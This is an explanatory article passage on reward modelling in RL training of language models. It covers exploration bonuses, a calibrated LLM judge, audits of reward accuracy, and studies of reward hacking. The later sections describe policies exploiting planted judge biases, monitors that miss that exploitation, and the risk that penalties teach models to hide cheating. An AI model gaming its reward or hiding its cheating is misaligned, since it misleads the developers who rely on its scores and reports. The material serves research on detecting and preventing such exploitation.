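The derivative of the bonus with respect to an answer's probability is $-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. In the example, the bonus pushes the common answer down nine times as hard as the rare one, and because the probabilities must sum to one, the rare answer becomes more likely. To avoid making good answers less likely, the researchers apply the bonus only to answers that lost their comparison.

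The bonus brought small gains on ordinary chat prompts. After three rounds, with a reward model supplying the new labels, three versions of the bonus raised the win rate from 78.4% to between 79.7% and 81.0% for Mistral, and from 73.1% to between 74.3% and 75.0% for Llama 3. The policies sampled more answers that the reference policy rarely gives, but the variety of their wording hardly changed.

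The bonus helped more on mathematics problems where exploration was necessary. Li and colleagues kept 12,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts, and used a verifier to label the answers. These are the shares of test problems solved at least once in 16 attempts:

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a bonus | 89.8% | 57.8% | 23.2% |
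| With the three versions of the bonus | 92.8–93.0% | 64.6–65.8% | 28.2–29.5% |

This bonus treats an answer as unexplored if the reference policy rarely gives it. Unlike the rewards for rare correct strategies, it doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, and it doesn't measure the reward model's uncertainty. Gibberish is also rare, so the policy has to learn from the labels which rare answers are worth keeping.

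### Labels, costs and the meaning of uncertainty

An invented example shows how much depends on new labels. Suppose an unusual answer has a 10% chance of being five points better than the conventional one and a 90% chance of being one point worse. Using it once loses 0.4 points on average. If no label ever arrives, using it 100 times loses 40. If a label arrives after the first use, the developers can keep the answer when it is better and drop it otherwise. The expected result over 100 uses is then a *gain* of 49.1 points:

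$$-0.4 + 99 \times 0.1 \times 5 = 49.1.$$

Pessimism suits best-of-N selection because, as in the first case, nobody corrects the score before the user receives the answer. Li and colleagues' mathematics training is like the second case, since a verifier labels every attempt.

More harmful errors can reverse this result. If the bad outcome is 100 points worse instead of one, the first use loses 89.5 points on average, and the later gains of 49.5 don't make up for it. A wrong answer to a practice problem does almost no harm, but a physical robot can break something on its first attempt. Developers of such a robot could explore in simulation and use pessimism on the hardware.

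The uncertainty estimate also has to distinguish promising answers from noise. If it is equally high for a new proof and for a string of random characters, pessimism suppresses both and optimism encourages both. If one in fifty of the encouraged answers is good, finding a good one takes about fifty labels. That is acceptable when an automatic verifier does the labelling but slow when a person spends several minutes on each label. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed worked no better than choosing them at random, so disagreement may not be a reliable guide to which answers to label.

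Uncertainty from disagreement among people calls for different treatment than uncertainty from missing data, because more labels reduce the second but don't make annotators agree about matters of taste. An optimistic method that rewarded both would keep returning to contested answers, because its bonus for them would never disappear. Singha's separation of the two would let a developer reward only the uncertainty that more labels can remove.

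Developers can also combine the two approaches, using optimism to choose which answers annotators label and pessimism to choose which answers users get. Using pessimism for both makes false negatives even harder to correct, because a good answer that the policy no longer produces gets no labels, so its penalty never falls.

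## Checking the reward on the policy's own answers during training

Pessimism and optimism both rely on an estimate of how wrong the scores might be. Developers can also measure the error directly by labelling some of the current policy's answers and comparing the labels with the scores. Most published calibration tests use fixed sets of answers instead.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, FuturixAI, 2026) measured calibration on every answer in a training run that used mathematics problems with known answers. A program checked each of the policy's answers against an answer key and logged the result, but the reward came from a judge that had no access to the key.

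### A frozen judge and 25,600 answers

The judge is a language model with 26 billion parameters. It receives a problem, a response and the question whether the final answer is correct, and a specially trained output layer gives a probability without generating any text. The system asks twice, with the two options in either order, and averages the results to cancel any preference for one position. It then corrects this probability $p$ with two constants:

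$$r = \sigma\big(a \log\tfrac{p}{1-p} + b\big).$$

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, then froze the judge. The fitted values, $a = 1.04$ and $b = -0.56$, lower a raw probability of 0.5 to 0.36.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step, for a total of 25,600 answers. A second run used the same 27-billion-parameter base model as the judge, with the same prompt and calibration data, but the researchers read its verdict from next-token probabilities, as is usual.

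| Measured on the policy's own answers | FuturixAI's judge | Usual readout |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Average score minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Lone correct answer among eight gets the top score | 59.3% | 52.3% |

The average score stayed slightly below the true accuracy throughout, and the gap didn't widen. If the policy had been exploiting the judge, the score would have risen faster than the accuracy. The ECE is also worth tracking, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel out in the average gap.

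However, a hundred steps is a short test. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in language-model judges. The policy exploited the bias in six runs, and in four of those it started only after step 100.

### A random reward and the answer key

To find out whether the judge caused the policy's improvement, Agnihotri and Kapoor repeated the training with two other rewards. One was a coin toss, and the other was the answer key itself. These are the results on 500 held-out problems:

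| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2% |
| Coin toss | 72.8% |
| Judge with the usual readout | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

A coin toss has error rates of 50% in both directions, so $J$ is zero and a policy should learn nothing from it. But in earlier experiments, Qwen models improved at mathematics even with random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces such gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly to test problems that had leaked into the model's original training data. On newly generated calculations, random rewards did not reliably improve performance. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a rival explanation based on how the algorithm clips large updates. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the coin toss gained only 0.65 points, which could be chance, so the judge's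 scores account for most of the 4.65-point gain.

Training with the answer key as the reward shows how much a nearly perfect reward would have achieved in the same setup. It also helps to explain why responses got longer. The average response grew from 837 tokens to 1,056 with FuturixAI's judge and to 1,049 with the answer key, so the growth was probably part of learning to solve the problems rather than a result of the policy exploiting the judge's preference for length.

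The 95% interval for the difference between the judge and the key runs from −1.75 to 1.5 points, so the judge could still be somewhat worse. Each reward had only one training run. The judge was also about fifteen times larger than the policy, and a judge closer to the policy in ability might do worse.

### Overconfidence on hard problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy on only the 1,758 problems where the starting policy got at most three of eight answers right. On these, the judge's mean score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge was therefore overconfident on these problems, though it had been slightly underconfident on the full set.

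The share of correct answers can explain both errors. In the calibration data it was 36%. Suppose the judge separates right from wrong answers equally well on the hard problems. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an answer with a given score is correct then change by

$$\log\frac{0.17}{0.83} - \log\frac{0.36}{0.64} = -1.01,$$

so a score of 0.5 now means a probability of only 0.27. On the full set the policy was right far more often than 36% of the time, which pushes the error the other way. A judge calibrated on a competent model's answers would for the same reason overrate an early policy's answers, even if it ranked them just as well.

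The researchers suggest refitting the two constants on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but they haven't tested this in training. In a separate test on code, answers that scored above 0.9 before calibration were correct only 74% of the time. Refitting on 100 labelled code answers lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.142 to 0.090.

### Calibrated scores that teach nothing

Suppose a policy is right 30% of the time on every problem, and a judge gives every answer a score of 0.3. The judge is perfectly calibrated, but all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. This is an extreme case of the low reward variance that slows training in Razin and colleagues' theory. The reason is visible in the gradient of the expected score,

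$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(r - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean score. If all the outputs that the policy is likely to produce score close to the mean, the gradient is almost zero. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are then small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

A reward model can rank almost every pair of outputs wrongly and still train the policy quickly if it scores one good output far above all the others and the policy sometimes produces that output. It is also possible for an accurate reward model to train the policy slowly.

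The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, but one reward model scores only A highly and another scores only B highly. A policy that sometimes gives A but almost never B will learn quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes gives B but almost never A.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a large reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the starting policy's own outputs and some between outputs from an existing dataset. They also made a compressed copy of the true reward, with the same ranking but smaller gaps. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they measured the following:

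| Reward used in training | Variance on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on the dataset's outputs | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under learned reward models and sometimes fell, so accuracy still mattered. The gain after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards,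 one of which the researchers designed to be slow.

In a second experiment with public reward models, the best one depended on the starting policy. One inaccurate model had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most, but the true reward did not.

The algorithm in these experiments doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. Doing so would largely undo a uniform compression of the scores. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets this division as an automatic step size that is larger on prompts where the rewards vary little and the objective curves less. The division can't help when the answers to a prompt don't differ in quality.

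In 57% of the groups in Agnihotri and Kapoor's training, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that when answers are marked only right or wrong, the spread of the marks within a group limits the size of the group-relative update. In a group of eight, the absolute advantages add up to 8 when four answers are right, 5.3 when one is right, and 0 when all or none are. FuturixAI's judge ranked answers better than the usual readout, but that could help only in the other 43% of groups. This may be why its policy finished 1.3 points ahead, a difference that could be chance.

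Partial credit can restore a training signal when every answer is wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor had their judge locate the first mistake in each failed solution, then scored the solution at half the fraction of steps that came before the mistake. A ten-step solution that first goes wrong at step seven earns 0.3. Training on the hard problems reached 75.7% with this credit added to the answer key and 75.3% with the key alone, again too small a difference to tell which is better.

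### An audit without an answer key

For most chat and writing tasks no answer key exists, so people have to label a sample of the policy's answers. How much they learn depends on which answers they pick. Errors tend to cluster by prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same question. At that correlation, 300 labels spent on complete groups of eight carry about as much information as

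$$\frac{300}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 64$$

independent ones. It is better to label one or two answers to each of many prompts. With two per prompt, the audit can also check whether the reward model ranks them correctly, which matters more for the policy update than the level of the scores.

Auditors can divide the answers by score, sample at random within each range, and weight the results by the size of the range. In this invented example they label 100 answers in each of three ranges:

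| Score | Share of all answers | Mean score | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 60% | 0.95 | 90 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 20% | 0.65 | 55 |
| Below 0.4 | 20% | 0.15 | 10 |

The weighted accuracy is 67%, while pooling the labels would give 52%. The mean score over all answers is 0.73, so the reward model overrates this policy by 6 points on average.

The method works even if the scores are badly calibrated, as Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, confirmed in simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 points if each group's share of the labels matched its size, and 4.56 points if all groups got the same number. Proportional sampling is therefore better for the overall gap. To search for exploits,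 auditors should take extra samples from the highest scores, which training reinforces. They also need some low-scoring answers from early in training, before any good answers that the reward model rejects disappear. (The energy score could help to pick out unfamiliar text, although it detected translated summaries poorly.)

The audit can't rule out rare errors. If an error occurs in a fraction $p$ of answers, the chance of finding none in 300 is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 0.01$. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. A run of 25,600 answers could still contain about 250 errors. If the sample is drawn only from the top-scoring tenth of answers, finding no errors shows, with the same confidence, that errors in that tenth make up less than about 0.1% of all answers.

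With scores as noisy as those of FuturixAI's judge, a random sample of 300 would measure the average gap to within about 3 points. That is enough to detect the 11-point overconfidence on hard problems, but not a drift of one or two points.

Three curves are worth plotting at every checkpoint: the mean score next to the labelled accuracy, the spread of scores within groups, and the share of top-scoring answers with any feature that looks like a shortcut. Wang and colleagues used the first and third to identify when exploitation began. Their judges added a bonus for a planted feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. They considered exploitation to have started when both the gap between the scores with and without the bonus had widened and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers.

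Researchers also tested whether a language model could find where exploitation began from the prompts, answers and scores alone. Over six runs, a system that compared early answers with late ones was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that read each step in isolation missed exploitation in three of the six runs. A boast or a stock phrase can look harmless in a single answer, so developers should keep early rollouts for comparison.

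Repeated audits increase the risk of a false alarm. If 20 independent audits each use a 95% interval, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs intervals that remain valid however often they are checked. A language model's judgements help decide which answers people label, and labels on answers that were unlikely to be selected get more weight. On comparisons of chatbots, an interval 10 points wide needed about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. The guarantee assumes that the answers all come from the same distribution, so it holds within one checkpoint but not across a training run.

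A second judge rarely reduces the number of human labels needed. If it accepts a share $q$ of the answers, their true accuracy is $(q - \rho^+)/J$, so people still have to label answers to estimate the judge's error rates. A small $J$ magnifies any uncertainty in these quantities. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a judge with another model on text questions. Even if the judge were free to run, only six pairings would have needed fewer human labels than a direct audit. During training, the judge's error rates would also change as the policy changed.

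### How a rare error spreads

An error too rare to appear in an audit can still take over if the policy produces it occasionally and it pays. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a language model with a billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden bonus for using one particular word. The company, which provides tools for training AI models, repeated the run with different words:

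| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The policy wrote 128 stories per step, so at first "Tuesday" came up about once in five steps. Each time, the update made it a little more likely.

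If the rewarded word has a constant advantage, its odds grow exponentially, and the time for its probability to reach one half is proportional to the logarithm of its initial odds. "Midnight" should then take 1.7 times as long as "forgotten", and it took 1.6 times as long. The rarest words took longer than this rule predicts (45 steps instead of 26 for "copper"), probably because many early steps contained no example of the word to reinforce.

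The bonus spread fastest when the policy could learn little from the real task. In another experiment, the policy had to write about exercise under a list of constraints and received a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When the visible reward required meeting every constraint, which the policy almost never managed, half the answers contained the word after 38 steps. This took 58 to 77 steps when the policy could improve gradually. Groups of answers that are all right or all wrong may therefore be dangerous as well as uninformative, because any remaining differences in score come from the reward model's errors. Some rare errors don't spread, however, such as the one involving the phrase "let me verify" in the arithmetic experiments.

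Researchers have tried to estimate how often a model exploits its reward while exploits are still too rare to sample. In EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, researchers gave a coding model the opening of a line of reasoning that leads to an exploit, let it continue, and corrected the estimate for how unlikely the model was to begin that way. Early estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low, because most early exploits were accidental and involved no reasoning about cheating. The trend in the estimates did predict which exploits would become common, but the test mainly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that were not. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found that the better a coding model could predict which faulty answers the tests would accept, the sooner and more severely it later exploited those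 tests.

### SimHack: predicting when exploitation begins

Deng and colleagues built SimHack to predict, before training starts, when half of the rollouts will use a loophole, which they call the onset of exploitation. They prefer prediction to penalising detected cheating, because a penalty can teach a model to hide its cheating.

For each programming problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that the policy solves it, exploits the loophole, or does neither, so it doesn't have to run a language model. At each simulated step it draws answers from these probabilities, computes their group-relative advantages, and adjusts the probabilities for all problems, since learning to cheat on one problem can encourage cheating on others. Its estimates of the size of these effects come from a few real training runs. To simulate a new run, it also needs sample answers from that run's starting policy.

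Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack on ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight training plans, which differed in learning rate, problem order and number of answers per problem. For comparison, they also estimated each plan's typical onset from five real runs of the same plan:

| Prediction from | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation between plans |
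|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same plan | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A simulator can be more accurate than real runs here because the onset varies widely from run to run, so five real runs give only a rough median. SimHack simulates 100 runs. One of the eight plans had zero error under both methods, presumably because none of its runs reached the onset. Without that plan, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

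The researchers then designed several orders for the training problems by hand, used the simulator to pick the four with the best predicted results, and trained real policies on them. The onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the policies solved slightly more problems honestly before it. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, made the onset earlier than many other orders did. Sampling more answers per problem also made it earlier, since this makes the policy more likely to find a rare exploit.

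Fitting SimHack took about 133 hours of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with 49 for one real run of the larger model, so it saves computing when developers want to compare many plans. It needs earlier runs in which the exploit occurred and a program that can recognise it, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has identified. The tests covered two known loopholes in one collection of programming problems.
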